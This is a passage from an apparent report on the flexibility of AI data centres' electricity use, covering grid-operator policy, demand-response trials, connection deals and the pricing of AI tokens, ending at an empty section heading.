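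Several researchers have tried to estimate the value of AI computing more systematically. In *Bits-to-Watts*, Billimoria and Byers (2026) used the rental prices of more than 75 kinds of cloud machine, most of them suited to AI, to infer what users would be willing to pay for electricity. The amount varied widely with the region, the time and the reliability of the service the customer had bought. A customer who pays less for a machine that the provider may take back shows that an interruption would do little harm.

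Zhou, Paredes and colleagues (2024), in *AI-focused HPC Data Centers Can Provide More Power Grid Flexibility*, looked at the cost of delaying work instead of abandoning it. They used an optimiser to reschedule real jobs from an AI computing centre's records so that the centre used less power when the grid needed it to. Each job could be late by at most 20% of its computing time. They assumed that customers would pay less for a late job, and estimated how much less by comparing the prices of faster and slower cloud machines.

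The estimated cost of reducing demand depended heavily on the cloud prices used. It was about $1 per kWh ($1,000 per MWh) at the 25th percentile of the estimates, about $6 per kWh at the median and $21 at the 75th percentile. These figures are for cuts equal to 30% of the largest reduction the data centre could offer, and deeper cuts cost more.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that helping the grid could be profitable for AI centres. A British scheme guaranteed about $3.80 per kWh for cutting electricity use when the grid was under strain, which would cover the low cost estimate but not the median one. But it ran only 38 events over two winters, and 34 of those were tests. In the Australian market they examined, the price exceeded $2.66 per kWh only 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. So an AI centre with low costs could make money from rare emergencies, but it would have little reason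 to respond to ordinary price rises.

One electricity industry estimate comes from Royal's *The Compute Heat Rate*. The compute heat rate is the highest electricity price an AI operator can pay before a computation becomes uneconomic, and Royal gives a blended figure of about $3,270 per MWh. For comparison, Royal writes in *Do Data Centers Increase Or Decrease Your Electric Bill?* that aluminium smelters shut down at $60–80 per MWh and steel mills reduce output at $80–120.

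AI computing is clearly worth more per unit of electricity than aluminium, but Royal's precise numbers are less certain. *The Compute Heat Rate* gives about $250 to well over $3,000, depending on the type of work. *Demand-Side Data Center Dispatch Revolution*, another of Royal's articles, gives $800–1,270 for basic chatbot services, about $8,000 for mid-tier training and more than $50,000 for running the most advanced models. Differences this large suggest that the result depends mostly on which revenue and which electricity use are included in the calculation.

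### PJM and the case for higher price caps

Royal's metric has nevertheless reached PJM, which operates the grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. In May 2026, PJM published a white paper on what to do about data centres that arrive faster than new power stations. PJM wrote it in response to its board, which had asked whether the assumptions behind PJM's market still held (PJM, 2026).

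In *Powering Reliability Through Market Design*, PJM's chief economist, Graf (2026), set out three paths without recommending any. PJM could require utilities and other suppliers to buy most of their power capacity years in advance. It could ration electricity during shortages, cutting off older customers only after large new users that hadn't brought their own generation. Or it could let energy prices rise much higher in emergencies. Rationing comes closest to a hard limit, and the emergency pricing path relies on a price.

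Graf also invited discussion of higher energy prices as a way to make large data centres more flexible. *PJM Just Cited the Compute Heat Rate* (Royal, 2026) quotes the white paper as saying that cutting back is "generally unattractive for most AI workloads" at the current cap of about $3,700 per MWh. At $10,000, according to the white paper, basic AI services and some contracted business work would stop first, mid-tier work would be close to its threshold for stopping, and the most advanced models would keep running.

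A graduated response like this would help a grid operator, because each price rise would remove a little more load, starting with the least valuable. But the white paper's numbers don't quite support it. If basic services stop being profitable at $800–1,270, they should already stop well below the existing cap, and mid-tier work at $8,000 should have stopped before the price reached $10,000. The blended figure of $6,300 that Royal quotes from the white paper is also nearly double the one in Royal's own announcement.

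One possible explanation is that revenue per MWh is a poor guide to when a data centre will cut back. The data centre may owe its customers a penalty for interruptions, or it may buy electricity at a fixed rate and so not pay the emergency price. If its contract covers all the electricity it uses at $50 per MWh, it saves only $50 by cutting 1 MWh, even when the market price is $5,000. If the contract is instead for a fixed quantity, it can sell the unused MWh back for $5,000, well above the $2,000 its GPUs would have earned.

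Graf's third path would combine higher prices with long-term contracts to protect customers. The higher prices would affect data centres only if those contracts were for fixed quantities. Graf also describes this path as a decade-long commitment, so it wouldn't help with a shortage in 2027 or 2028.

### The last few per cent

Another weakness of the GPU calculation and the figures from whole contracts is that they divide total revenue by total electricity use, which gives the average value of a megawatt-hour. A grid under strain usually needs a data centre to make a small reduction rather than shut down completely, and the operator can choose which work to give up. The energy economist Severin Borenstein has argued that the last few per cent of computing may be worth far less than the average.

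Suppose a 100 MW data centre earns an average of $2,000 per MWh. Customers' urgent requests use 90 MW and are worth about $2,180 per MWh, while experiments that could wait until tomorrow use the other 10 MW and are worth $400 per MWh. The operator should pause the experiments as soon as electricity costs more than $400 per MWh. If it looked only at the average, it would keep running them until the price reached $2,000.

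Real data centres probably do some low-value work, such as the jobs that can wait, which Anthropic runs at half price. Anthropic's own research, which nobody pays for by the hour, may be another example. Delaying an experiment also loses much less value than cancelling it if there is spare capacity later. The AI centre in Zhou and colleagues' main example used an average of 81% of its capacity, which left some room to catch up.

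Operators can also slow chips down instead of switching them off. If a GPU can use 20% less power and lose only 10% of its speed, the electricity saved was producing half the average value per MWh. In the example of a GPU earning $2,000 per MWh, slowing it down would be worthwhile once electricity cost more than $1,000 per MWh.

The value of the last few per cent also depends on how busy the data centre is. In Pyltsov and Zeng's model, GPU time has a price only when GPUs are scarce. The same data centre could therefore be quite sensitive to electricity prices on a quiet night and barely respond to them on a busy afternoon, much as a miner's response varies with the hashprice.

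The main argument against Borenstein is that an operator with low-value work could rent its GPUs to somebody else. If other customers are waiting to pay $2 an hour, using a GPU for an experiment worth $0.40 costs the operator $1.60, and a profit-seeking operator would stop the experiment whatever the price of electricity. In a perfectly flexible rental market, even the least valuable hour would be worth roughly the market price. In practice, contracts often last for years, and it is difficult to find a customer for a few thousand GPUs for one afternoon. Borenstein is more likely to be right the harder it is for operators to resell small amounts of computing at short notice.

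The miner data and cloud prices don't show what electricity price would persuade owners of AI data centres to slow their machines. Zhou and colleagues assumed a single price for computing time, so their model included no especially low-value jobs, and list prices for cloud machines leave out work that companies do for themselves. Trials in which AI clusters followed power targets show only that the machines can slow down. Researchers would need hourly load data like ERCOT gave Majumder for the miners, but from AI data centres that pay the wholesale price.

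## AI data centres that cut power on request

A grid operator that needs less demand at a particular moment can send a dispatch instruction, an order to reach a stated power level at a stated time, instead of relying on a price. Trials in Phoenix and London have tested whether AI clusters can follow such orders. Emerald AI, which sells the software that controls the clusters, led both papers on the trials. Some co-authors work for NVIDIA, which makes the chips and would also benefit if AI data centres could connect to the grid sooner.

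### Phoenix, May 2025

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the software on 256 GPUs in an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. Local utilities required the cluster to use 25% less power than its average for three hours, with a gradual 15-minute ramp at each end and no rebound above its earlier level. The team forecast when demand on each of two utilities' grids would peak, and ran the test during those hours on 1 and 3 May. The cluster met the target both times. It also cut its power by 15% and then by a further 10%, as required, in a re-enactment of a Californian emergency from August 2020.

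The team reports 33 experiments of three to six hours each, totalling 212 jobs. It assigned each job to one of four tiers, which allowed the job's average speed over the experiment to fall not at all, or by up to 10%, 25% or 50%. The team divided the cluster's 32 servers, each with eight GPUs, among the tiers in four different ways.

| Job mix | Servers with no slowdown allowed | Up to 10% | Up to 25% | Up to 50% | Power saved if every job slowed to its limit |
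|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 36% |
| 2 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 35% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 38% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes a job running at half speed uses half the power. The work that could not be slowed was inference for users waiting for an answer. Training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower task) could be slowed by a quarter or a half, and so could some of the inference in the third mix.

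According to Colangelo and colleagues, the cluster hit its power target in every experiment and no job slowed by more than its tier allowed. This is less surprising given the table, which shows that even in the hardest mix, the tiers left just enough room for a 25% cut. The team had chosen those tiers after consulting industry partners, and no paying customer had agreed to them. The team measured the cut in GPU power, so the percentage cut for the whole building, including its fans, pumps and ordinary processors, was probably smaller.

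### How a cluster uses less power

The gentlest method is to lower the power limit on each GPU. The chip then runs its clock more slowly, which lets it run at a lower voltage. The power a chip uses for switching is proportional to its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage, so the two reductions compound. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Standby, or Stand Firm?* gives an example in which the clock slows by 10% and the voltage falls by 5%. Power falls to 0.9 × 0.95², or about 81% of its earlier level.

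As the power limit falls, each further watt saved slows the work more. The Phoenix GPUs normally ran at up to 400 watts. Limits slightly below that reduced speed only a little, but lower ones reduced it much more. Moderate limits slowed training a model from scratch more than they slowed fine-tuning or inference.

The software can also pause a job after saving a checkpoint, a copy of the job's progress from which training can resume. A third method is to restart the job from its checkpoint on fewer GPUs. Both methods can cut a lot of power quickly, but saving and reloading the checkpoint takes time, which matters less for a training run that lasts weeks than for a job that lasts an hour.

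The best way to cut power depends on whose work the operator wants to protect. In Phoenix, spreading lower power limits across all the flexible jobs kept average speed highest, while pausing the most tolerant jobs first disturbed the fewest jobs. On 1 May, the software paused some jobs and gave others fewer GPUs. On 3 May, it combined pauses with lower power limits.

### London, and requests sent to Chicago

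*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test on newer chips. The cluster, in London, had 96 GPUs and drew about 130 kilowatts. Over five days, Britain's National Grid and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry-funded research group, sent it 22 dispatch events containing more than 200 power targets and ramp limits. Some came with several minutes' notice and some with none. The software also had no advance information about which jobs would arrive or when they would finish.

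Many of the test events replayed real ones. One imitated the surge in demand when millions of people watching a football match switch on their kettles during a break. Another imitated the sudden loss of power stations after a lightning strike in 2019, and the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests, the cluster cut its power by 40% in about a minute, and held cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours.

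The cluster met every target, and the highest-priority jobs kept running at nearly full speed because the software slowed or delayed the others first. But all the jobs were training, fine-tuning or large batches of requests with nobody waiting for the answers, so the London results apply best to clusters that do mostly background work.

Williams and colleagues also tried moving requests resembling live traffic between cities. Two clusters of 80 GPUs each, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago, ran the same language model. When the researchers lowered the power limit in Ashburn for three hours, a program that divides requests between the clusters detected the slower responses and sent more requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts. Users of the Ashburn cluster would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to begin, which few people would notice.

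The paper describes this as moving 10% of live traffic, although a benchmarking tool generated the requests. The second data centre also uses electricity to do the work it receives. Ashburn and Chicago are both on PJM's grid, so moving work between them can relieve crowded power lines in Virginia but helps little when the whole region is short of power.

### What a power target leaves out

In both trials, the clusters received power targets set by others rather than prices. The software looked for the least disruptive way to meet each target. Nobody offered the operator money for each megawatt-hour saved, and the software never compared a payment with the value of the work it was delaying. The trials are therefore good evidence that an AI cluster can reduce its power by a quarter or more for several hours, but they did not test the price at which an owner would choose to do so.

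In one London test, the cluster responded to a signal that worked more like a price. The signal, updated every five minutes, showed how much carbon dioxide the grid was emitting per unit of electricity, and the cluster used less power when that figure was higher. An operator could connect an electricity price to the same software, but someone would still have to decide how high the price must be before the cluster slows down.

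In *Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers*, Ji, Crozier and Liska (2026) simulated an operator deciding when to run jobs. The data centre had 100 servers with four GPUs each, and 150 invented jobs that paid $2.30 per GPU-hour. A scheduler chose when to start each job to maximise revenue minus the cost of electricity. Electricity normally cost $10 per MWh, but for one hour the price rose to between $30 and $5,000.

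A price of $30 was enough to save about 12 of roughly 200 kilowatts. Two-thirds of the saving came from chilling the cooling system beforehand and letting it warm up during the expensive hour. The rest came from moving small jobs that had been filling gaps in the schedule and could run at another time without delaying other work. Raising the price to $600 saved almost no more power. The scheduler delayed a substantial amount of other work only when the price rose above $3,000.

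That fits Borenstein's argument that the last few per cent of computing is worth much less than the average. It also suggests a large gap between the 6% that an ordinary price rise might achieve and the 25–40% that clusters achieved when ordered to cut power. The real gap may be smaller, because the simulated scheduler could only choose when jobs started and couldn't lower GPU power limits, a method that worked well in Phoenix.

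A scheduler that knew all five days' jobs in advance saved 71 kilowatt-hours during the expensive hour, compared with 12 for a realistic scheduler. A company that plans its own training runs should therefore find it easier to respond to prices than a cloud provider whose customers submit jobs without warning.

### Faster connection as payment

Semafor's *Data centers' new strategy to reduce power crunch* (2026) describes data centres agreeing to cut their power use in exchange for cash or "express access to the grid". Faster access can be worth far more than cash, because new data centres may otherwise wait years for power lines and power stations. A utility may be able to connect a data centre before all of these are ready if it can count on the data centre using less power when the grid is most strained.

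Suppose a 100 MW data centre earns $2,000 per MWh. It agrees to cut its power use by 25% for 200 hours a year in return for connecting to the grid one year earlier.

1. The cuts total 5,000 MWh a year, which costs the operator $10 million in revenue.
2. The extra year of operation brings in about $1.75 billion.
3. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 million per megawatt, running the data centre for that year costs about $850 million.
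4. The extra year therefore earns a profit of about $900 million, enough to pay for 90 years of cuts.

The profit would be smaller if the operator could have used the same chips elsewhere while it waited, or if competition had lowered the price of computing. But even a tenth of the profit would cover the cost of nine years of power cuts.

Colangelo and colleagues cite research suggesting that the US grid could accommodate up to 100 gigawatts (GW) of new data centres if they cut their power use by 25% for 200 hours a year. Those hours make up 2.3% of the year, not "far less than 1%" as the paper states, but a 25% cut during them reduces annual electricity use by only about 0.6%.

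A Duke University team's estimates, which the Foundation for American Innovation summarises, are similar. The team found room for 76 GW if large new users gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity, and 98 GW if they gave up 0.5%. In PJM's region, giving up 0.5% would make room for 17.8 GW, a little over half the growth that PJM expects by 2030. But the team pooled all the supply and demand in each region, as if power could flow freely within it. A data centre can't use spare capacity elsewhere in its region if its local substation is full.

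The foundation argues that operators can accept fairly large cuts if the terms are clear. Giving up 5% of a site's computing every year would take 20 years to cancel out the benefit of starting a year earlier. An operator has more reason to refuse if the utility can demand unlimited cuts, because the operator then can't estimate its losses or promise its own customers a reliable service. A workable contract would therefore limit the hours of cuts, require notice and specify who has to cut first.

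Early connection rewards a data centre before the first emergency, so the data centre gains nothing more by cutting power when the grid operator asks. If customers are waiting for computing, the data centre's operator may be tempted to keep running. The contract therefore has to rely on a penalty or on equipment that makes the cut automatically, like the controllers in the Canadian household trial.

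Compliance is easy to check if the contract caps the power that the site may draw during an emergency. A promised percentage cut would have to be measured against a baseline, which the operator could inflate, as the paper mills did.

### Google's and OpenAI's agreements

Google has signed the broadest set of contracts so far. In *Google Signs Deal for Demand Response Capacity for Data Centers*, Terrell, Google's head of advanced energy, writes that the company has put 1 GW of demand response into long-term contracts with several US utilities, and names Indiana Michigan Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy. When a utility needs help, Google can limit or postpone some of its machine-learning work, or move it elsewhere.

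Terrell presents faster connection as a main benefit of the newer contracts. The announcement doesn't include a payment per MWh or a maximum number of hours, so it can't be used to calculate the price at which Google would slow its machines. The 1 GW is the amount the utilities can ask Google to cut, and Terrell doesn't report how much it has actually cut. Flexibility will be available only at certain sites, and will be limited at each.

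According to CNA's *Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions*, OpenAI has made a larger promise for a single planned 3.2 GW facility in Georgia, agreeing to draw up to 1 GW less from the grid when the grid is under strain. That is 31% of the site's capacity, similar to the cuts in London. Because the promise covers only power from the grid, OpenAI might be able to keep it by using batteries or generators, without reducing its computing.

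CNA describes most such arrangements to date as pilots or one-off deals, but the industry is trying to standardise them. In March 2026, EPRI published a method for utilities and technology companies to follow. In June, Trabish (2026) reported in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that the two sides were still looking for common operating guidelines. In September, Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI launched an alliance to promote flexible data centres.

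### Compulsory cuts

A government can also require data centres to cut their power use even if they have not signed a contract to do so. Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, requires customers of at least 75 MW that connect after the end of that year to be able to cut their use when the grid operator starts disconnecting customers to prevent a wider blackout. The law also creates a new paid emergency service.

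In August 2025, PJM proposed a standby class of service for large new users, who would lose power first in a shortage. PJM could have placed data centres in this class against their will. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others objected, and the Foundation for American Innovation reports that PJM dropped the compulsory part on 1 October. The companies proposed voluntary cuts instead, including a paid programme limited to between 24 and 100 hours a year.

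In January 2026, PJM's board revived a version of the idea by adopting a policy called "connect and manage" for large new users that didn't bring their own power generation. By July it had become the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. According to PJM's summary, these users could connect without new generating capacity, but in limited circumstances they would have to reduce their load or switch to on-site backup power.

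PJM filed the plan with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on 13 August. The American Public Power Association says the plan would have applied to large new users that had neither brought their own generation by 1 June 2027 nor secured other supply. PJM would have told each affected area to cut demand in proportion to its share of this unsupported load. The association adds that these cuts would have come before PJM called on the customers it already pays to reduce their use in emergencies.

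This approach would have given PJM a more predictable reduction than a price would. But PJM would have divided the cuts by megawatts, regardless of what each data centre was doing. An area full of urgent medical or payment services could have faced the same proportional cut as one full of experiments. The utilities might have distributed the cuts more sensibly within each area, but the formula would not have encouraged them to.

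The plan did include one choice that works like a price, because a data centre could avoid the cuts by paying for new capacity. PJM separately proposed an auction for such capacity, capped at $555 per megawatt per day, or about $203,000 per megawatt a year. A data centre earning $2,000 per MWh makes that much per megawatt in about 100 hours. If capacity were available at the ceiling price, an operator would do better to accept the cuts unless it expected more than about 100 hours of complete shutdown a year.

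FERC rejected the curtailment plan on 9 October on two main grounds. The first was that parts of the plan appeared to "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted in T&D World, *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*). In the United States the states regulate retail electricity sales, and data centres mostly buy their power as retail customers. The second was possible discrimination against large users (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

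FERC approved a registry of users of at least 50 MW, so PJM can find out where they are and whether they have their own power supply. But PJM can't order them to cut their use before everyone else. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, thinks data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers do. He wants the states to write that rule and grid operators to use it only after exhausting voluntary demand response. PJM's plan would have made the mandatory cuts first.

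### The June 2026 orders

FERC's own approach is to make voluntary limits easier to buy. On 18 June 2026, it opened proceedings against the six regional grid operators it regulates. Holland & Knight's *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework For Large Loads And Co-Located Generation* lists the six, which don't include the Texas operator, ERCOT.

FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) preliminarily finds that PJM's rules appear unjust and unreasonable, partly because they offer no suitable service to large users that are willing and able to limit the power they take from the grid. FERC asks PJM to defend its rules or propose better ones, and suggests two additions.

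The first is a temporary service for a customer that wants to connect before the grid operator has finished building the necessary equipment, and would accept interruptions until then. The second is a permanent service with a maximum draw in megawatts. The customer could buy it with or without a guarantee against interruption. A data centre that needed 100 MW but could manage on 70 MW might buy guaranteed service for 70 MW and interruptible service for the other 30 MW.

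Such a customer pays for its use of the grid, so the arrangement includes a price. But once the customer chooses a maximum draw, that maximum works as a hard limit. FERC notes that customers must have control or protection equipment to keep their draw within the approved level.

These services are further along for data centres attached directly to power stations. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on the same day, covers those data centres. According to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026), the commission upheld its earlier decision requiring PJM to offer them the temporary and permanent services, but accepted only part of PJM's proposed wording.

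The rules for other large users are still undecided. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* gives the original deadline for PJM's answer as 17 August, which could be extended by up to 90 days, and says others then have 30 days to respond. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reported the answers on 17 November, so the time for responses runs into mid-December. PJM proposed to study new power stations and large new users together in a one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible loads, users that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs.

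The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, is ahead of the others. Since 1 July 2026, it has offered large users quicker connection if they accept defined power cuts. Climate Solutions Law (2026) reports that SPP was also preparing a service for large users that respond to prices, and aimed to file it with FERC by 16 November. That service could eventually let researchers compare a data centre's electricity use with the price it faced, which is the evidence missing from Phoenix and London.

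### Generators, rare emergencies and scale

A data centre can appear flexible to the grid without doing any less computing. Most have backup generators, often diesel ones, and can run them when the utility asks for a cut, which exposes people living nearby to exhaust fumes. This makes financial sense whenever the fuel costs less than the computing is worth. At a few hundred dollars per MWh, diesel is much cheaper than stopping work worth $2,000 per MWh.

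Backup generators are already part of emergency planning. When PJM expected a shortage in mid-October 2026, the US Department of Energy allowed it to call on backup generation as a last resort before the highest level of emergency. T&D World reports a government estimate that more than 35 GW of backup generation sits unused across the country.

A data centre that runs a generator helps a grid operator prevent a blackout as much as one that postpones the same number of megawatts of training. The Phoenix and London clusters made their cuts without generators or batteries, so data centres have a cleaner option. But a high electricity price might only persuade a data centre's operator to switch to another source of power. To find out whether the price had reduced the AI systems' computing, researchers would need to measure that computing as well as the draw from the grid.

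Another objection is that these arrangements have faced few real emergencies. The Phoenix team chose its own test days, and the cluster's owner in London had agreed to the tests there. In a real shortage, an operator might have an important training run to finish or customers threatening to leave. Advocates can reply that emergencies are meant to be rare, and that the London tests included 22 events in five days, some without warning. Those tests are strong evidence that the software works, but weaker evidence that owners would cooperate in a real shortage, because they had nothing to lose by cooperating in the tests.

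The remaining uncertainty is whether much larger sites can do the same. OpenAI's promised 1 GW cut is more than 7,000 times the London cluster's entire power draw. In some ways a larger site should be easier to manage, because it has more jobs to choose from and every GPU has its own power limit. But a single training run can occupy thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, so slowing some of them holds up the rest. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a large site would have to coordinate its computing with its cooling and electrical equipment.

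Most data centres that EPRI surveyed thought they could cut their peak power by 10–30%, depending on the type of facility, CNA reports. The London result was at or above the top of that range, but on a cluster with no live customers. SPP's early experience suggests that how fast data centres cut power will matter too. Soon after its conditional service began, SPP was working on a minimum rate at which large users must reduce their load, according to Climate Solutions Law.

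## Charging people for AI computing

A data centre's operator can slow or postpone work, but its customers decide how much there is. The idea of charging them for what they use is almost as old as shared computers.

### Bidding for computer time

Ivan Sutherland's *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968) describes how researchers at Harvard University shared a PDP-1 computer in the 1960s. Each user had an allowance of a made-up currency called yen, and people on more important projects had larger allowances. To reserve time, a user wrote a bid on a schedule that everyone could see. Anyone who bid more could take the slot, and the displaced user could then use the yen to bid for another slot.

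Popular hours became expensive, so someone with few yen could get more time by working at night. Users got their yen back after each session, so nobody had a monthly allowance to rush to use up at the end of the month. Because the yen were worthless outside the computer room, the price of an hour reflected only how much other users wanted it.

Researchers returned to the idea every few years over the following decades, but by 2005 it had still not caught on, as Shneidman, Ng and colleagues noted in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*. One obstacle is that people planning their work want to know what they will get and what it will cost. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes two working auctions, one of them for PlanetLab, a shared network of research computers. Some users could not or would not accept the uncertainty of bidding,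 so the researchers let them pay a higher fixed price to get computing immediately.

Google tried an auction on a much larger scale. Its engineering teams shared clusters of computers around the world, some badly overcrowded and others half empty. Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2009), in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, describe how the company gave each team a budget of internal dollars and let teams buy, sell and trade computing. An auction worked like this:

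1. Google set a starting price for the processors, memory and disk space in each cluster. The price was above cost where the cluster was busy and at or below cost where it was quiet.
2. Each team submitted a bid saying what it wanted, which clusters would do, and the most it would pay.
3. A program found the cheapest option each team would accept at current prices, and dropped any team whose cheapest option cost more than its limit.
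4. Where demand still exceeded supply, the program raised the price a little and went back to step 3.
5. Once nothing was oversubscribed, every winner paid the same final price per unit.

Suppose a busy cluster has 100 processors for sale at a starting price of $10 per processor. Three teams want 50 each and will pay at most $12, $15 and $20 per processor. The price rises until it passes $12 and the first team drops out. The other two pay just over $12, whatever their limits were. If the first team had also been willing to use a quiet cluster at $8, the program would have sent it there at the start.

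Google ran six of these auctions over several months. Prices rose in the crowded clusters, and several large teams sold their space there and moved somewhere cheaper. Other teams paid a large premium to stay, because rebuilding their software to run elsewhere would have cost more. Google's managers couldn't easily have known which teams would save money by moving. Teams also learned to bid more accurately. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winner's limit and the price it paid fell from 0.9% to 0.1%.

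The experiment had no control group, and Google's starting prices already steered teams to some extent, so it isn't clear how much the bidding added. Some teams also learned to profit from price differences between auctions, and Google tightened its budgeting in response. Teams still had hard limits, because they were buying quotas and the bidding set the size of each team's quota.

### What AI customers pay now

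Most AI companies avoid the uncertainty of an auction by publishing a price list. Some lists vary with the time of day. In February 2025, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was offering discounts between 12.30 am and 8.30 am Beijing time to reduce spikes in demand. During those hours, it charged half the usual price for its V3 model and a quarter of the usual price for its R1 model.

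DeepSeek returned to the idea in August 2026, but this time it raised its prices first. According to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026), the company wanted customers to shift work to less busy periods. The table combines the September rates from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* with earlier rates from Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization* and Rai's article.

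| DeepSeek V4 Pro, per million tokens | Before the change | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from cache | $0.004 | $0.022 | $0.044 |
| Read afresh | $0.44 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| Written | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |

Cached tokens had the largest percentage increase in price. The median request to GitHub Copilot's coding agent is mostly cached text, and DeepSeek's charge for such a request would have risen from about 0.26 cents to 1.04 cents at peak times and 0.52 cents at the discounted off-peak rate, which is still about twice the old price.

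Peak rates apply from 9 am to noon and from 2 pm to 6 pm in Beijing. The Standard's *DeepSeek applies off-peak API pricing on weekends, slashing bills by half* reports that they also applied at weekends for the first week, until DeepSeek dropped that rule to help balance the load on its computers. The remaining 35 peak hours a week all fall in the evening or at night in the United States. An American company working ordinary office hours therefore gets the lower rate without moving any work to different hours, just as the family on holiday earns a reward for not using electricity it wouldn't have used anyway.

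Customers can also respond by switching sellers. Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $1.20 per million tokens written. That is slightly below the peak price of DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash model ($1.32) but well above its off-peak price (66 cents). A customer who switches to Luna at 9 am moves the work from DeepSeek's computers to OpenAI's.

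These prices don't last long. By late November, DeepSeek had a newer small model, V4.1 Flash. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) lists it at 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Vantage estimates that customers there paid about half a cent per million tokens read, far below the listed price, because nearly all of that text came from the cache.

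Another kind of discount is available at any time of day to customers who can wait. Anthropic charges half price for such jobs and can run them whenever it has spare computers, so customers don't need to know when that is. The discount may also have a purpose unrelated to congestion. The Main Thread, a newsletter, describes batch discounts and similar features as textbook price discrimination, in which a seller charges less to customers who would otherwise buy less. A company whose work was never urgent can get the discount without changing its behaviour.

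The biggest recent change has been in subscriptions. GitHub sells a programming assistant, Copilot, for a monthly fee. Until June 2026, the fee included a number of "premium requests", and a quick question could cost the user as much as an agent working alone for several hours. When it announced the change, GitHub (2026) said it had been absorbing much of the rising cost of long sessions and could no longer sustain this.

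Since 1 June, GitHub's $10 monthly plan has included $10 of credits, which users spend at each model's published price per token. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5, the median agent request described above would cost about 6 cents, so the credits would cover roughly 160 requests. An agent can make dozens of requests in one task. Users who run out of credits can buy more, but GitHub no longer lets them continue with a cheaper model instead.

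Someone who expects to have credits left at the end of the month still has no financial reason to economise. GitHub pools the credits of all employees in a company, so one person's unused credits can cover a colleague's heavier use. The company then uses more of the credits it has bought, but a light user's restraint may not save it any money.

### How much use changes with price

To predict what a tariff will do, a seller needs to know the elasticity of demand for tokens. The most careful estimates are in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter. Anyone can download and run an open-source model, so several companies often sell the same one at different prices, and the paper uses these price differences. If one company cuts its price, any increase in its sales can't be due to the model being better.

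The data contain 32,539 observations, each giving one company's sales of one model on one day. Comparing all models on the same day gave an elasticity of −0.55, but this is misleading because better models tend to be more expensive and more popular. Comparing sellers of the same model gave −1.08. The preferred estimate of −1.11 also adjusts for lasting differences between sellers and daily changes in each model's popularity. Its margin of error is about −0.7 to −1.5.

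This elasticity describes one seller's sales, and most of the extra tokens may come from its competitors. Suppose a seller of 100 million tokens a day cuts its price by 10%, and customers move 11 million tokens a day to it from a rival. Its sales rise by 11%, an elasticity of about −1.1, but total AI use stays the same. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller.

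OpenRouter can also choose the seller automatically, based partly on price, so some of the measured response may come from this software rather than from people, much as Ontario's thermostats responded to prices their owners would have ignored.

*Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a separate newsletter analysis of OpenRouter data by whoisnnamdi, also found an elasticity of almost exactly one. Price explained only 18% of the variation in how much customers used a given model.

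Other published figures are less useful. *State of AI* (2026), based on 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a model with a 10% lower price had only 0.5–0.7% more use. But this compares different models. In the same data, Claude Sonnet 4 cost 37 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small model, yet customers used it more than 8,000 times as much because it was better. The comparison therefore doesn't show how use would change if Anthropic changed its price.

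*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives an elasticity of 1.42 (leaving out the minus sign) and presents it as empirical evidence that cheaper AI leads to higher total spending. But the number comes from a simulation, so it depends on what the researchers assumed about customers.

Some indirect evidence suggests that better models increase AI use more than lower prices do. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, studied more than 13 million reviews on the website Trustpilot from 2023 and 2024. They theorized that some people were using AI to write fake reviews, so they looked at review activity in the days after OpenAI released a model or cut a price. Activity surged briefly after releases, but they detected no increase in volume after price cuts.

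They couldn't tell which reviews came from AI, and some of the new models were much cheaper than the old ones. But the result is plausible, because AI text was already so cheap. At OpenAI's price in March 2023, a 100-word review cost about 0.03 cents. Halving that would hardly matter to anyone, whereas a model that wrote more convincing reviews might.

### When cheaper tokens raise the bill

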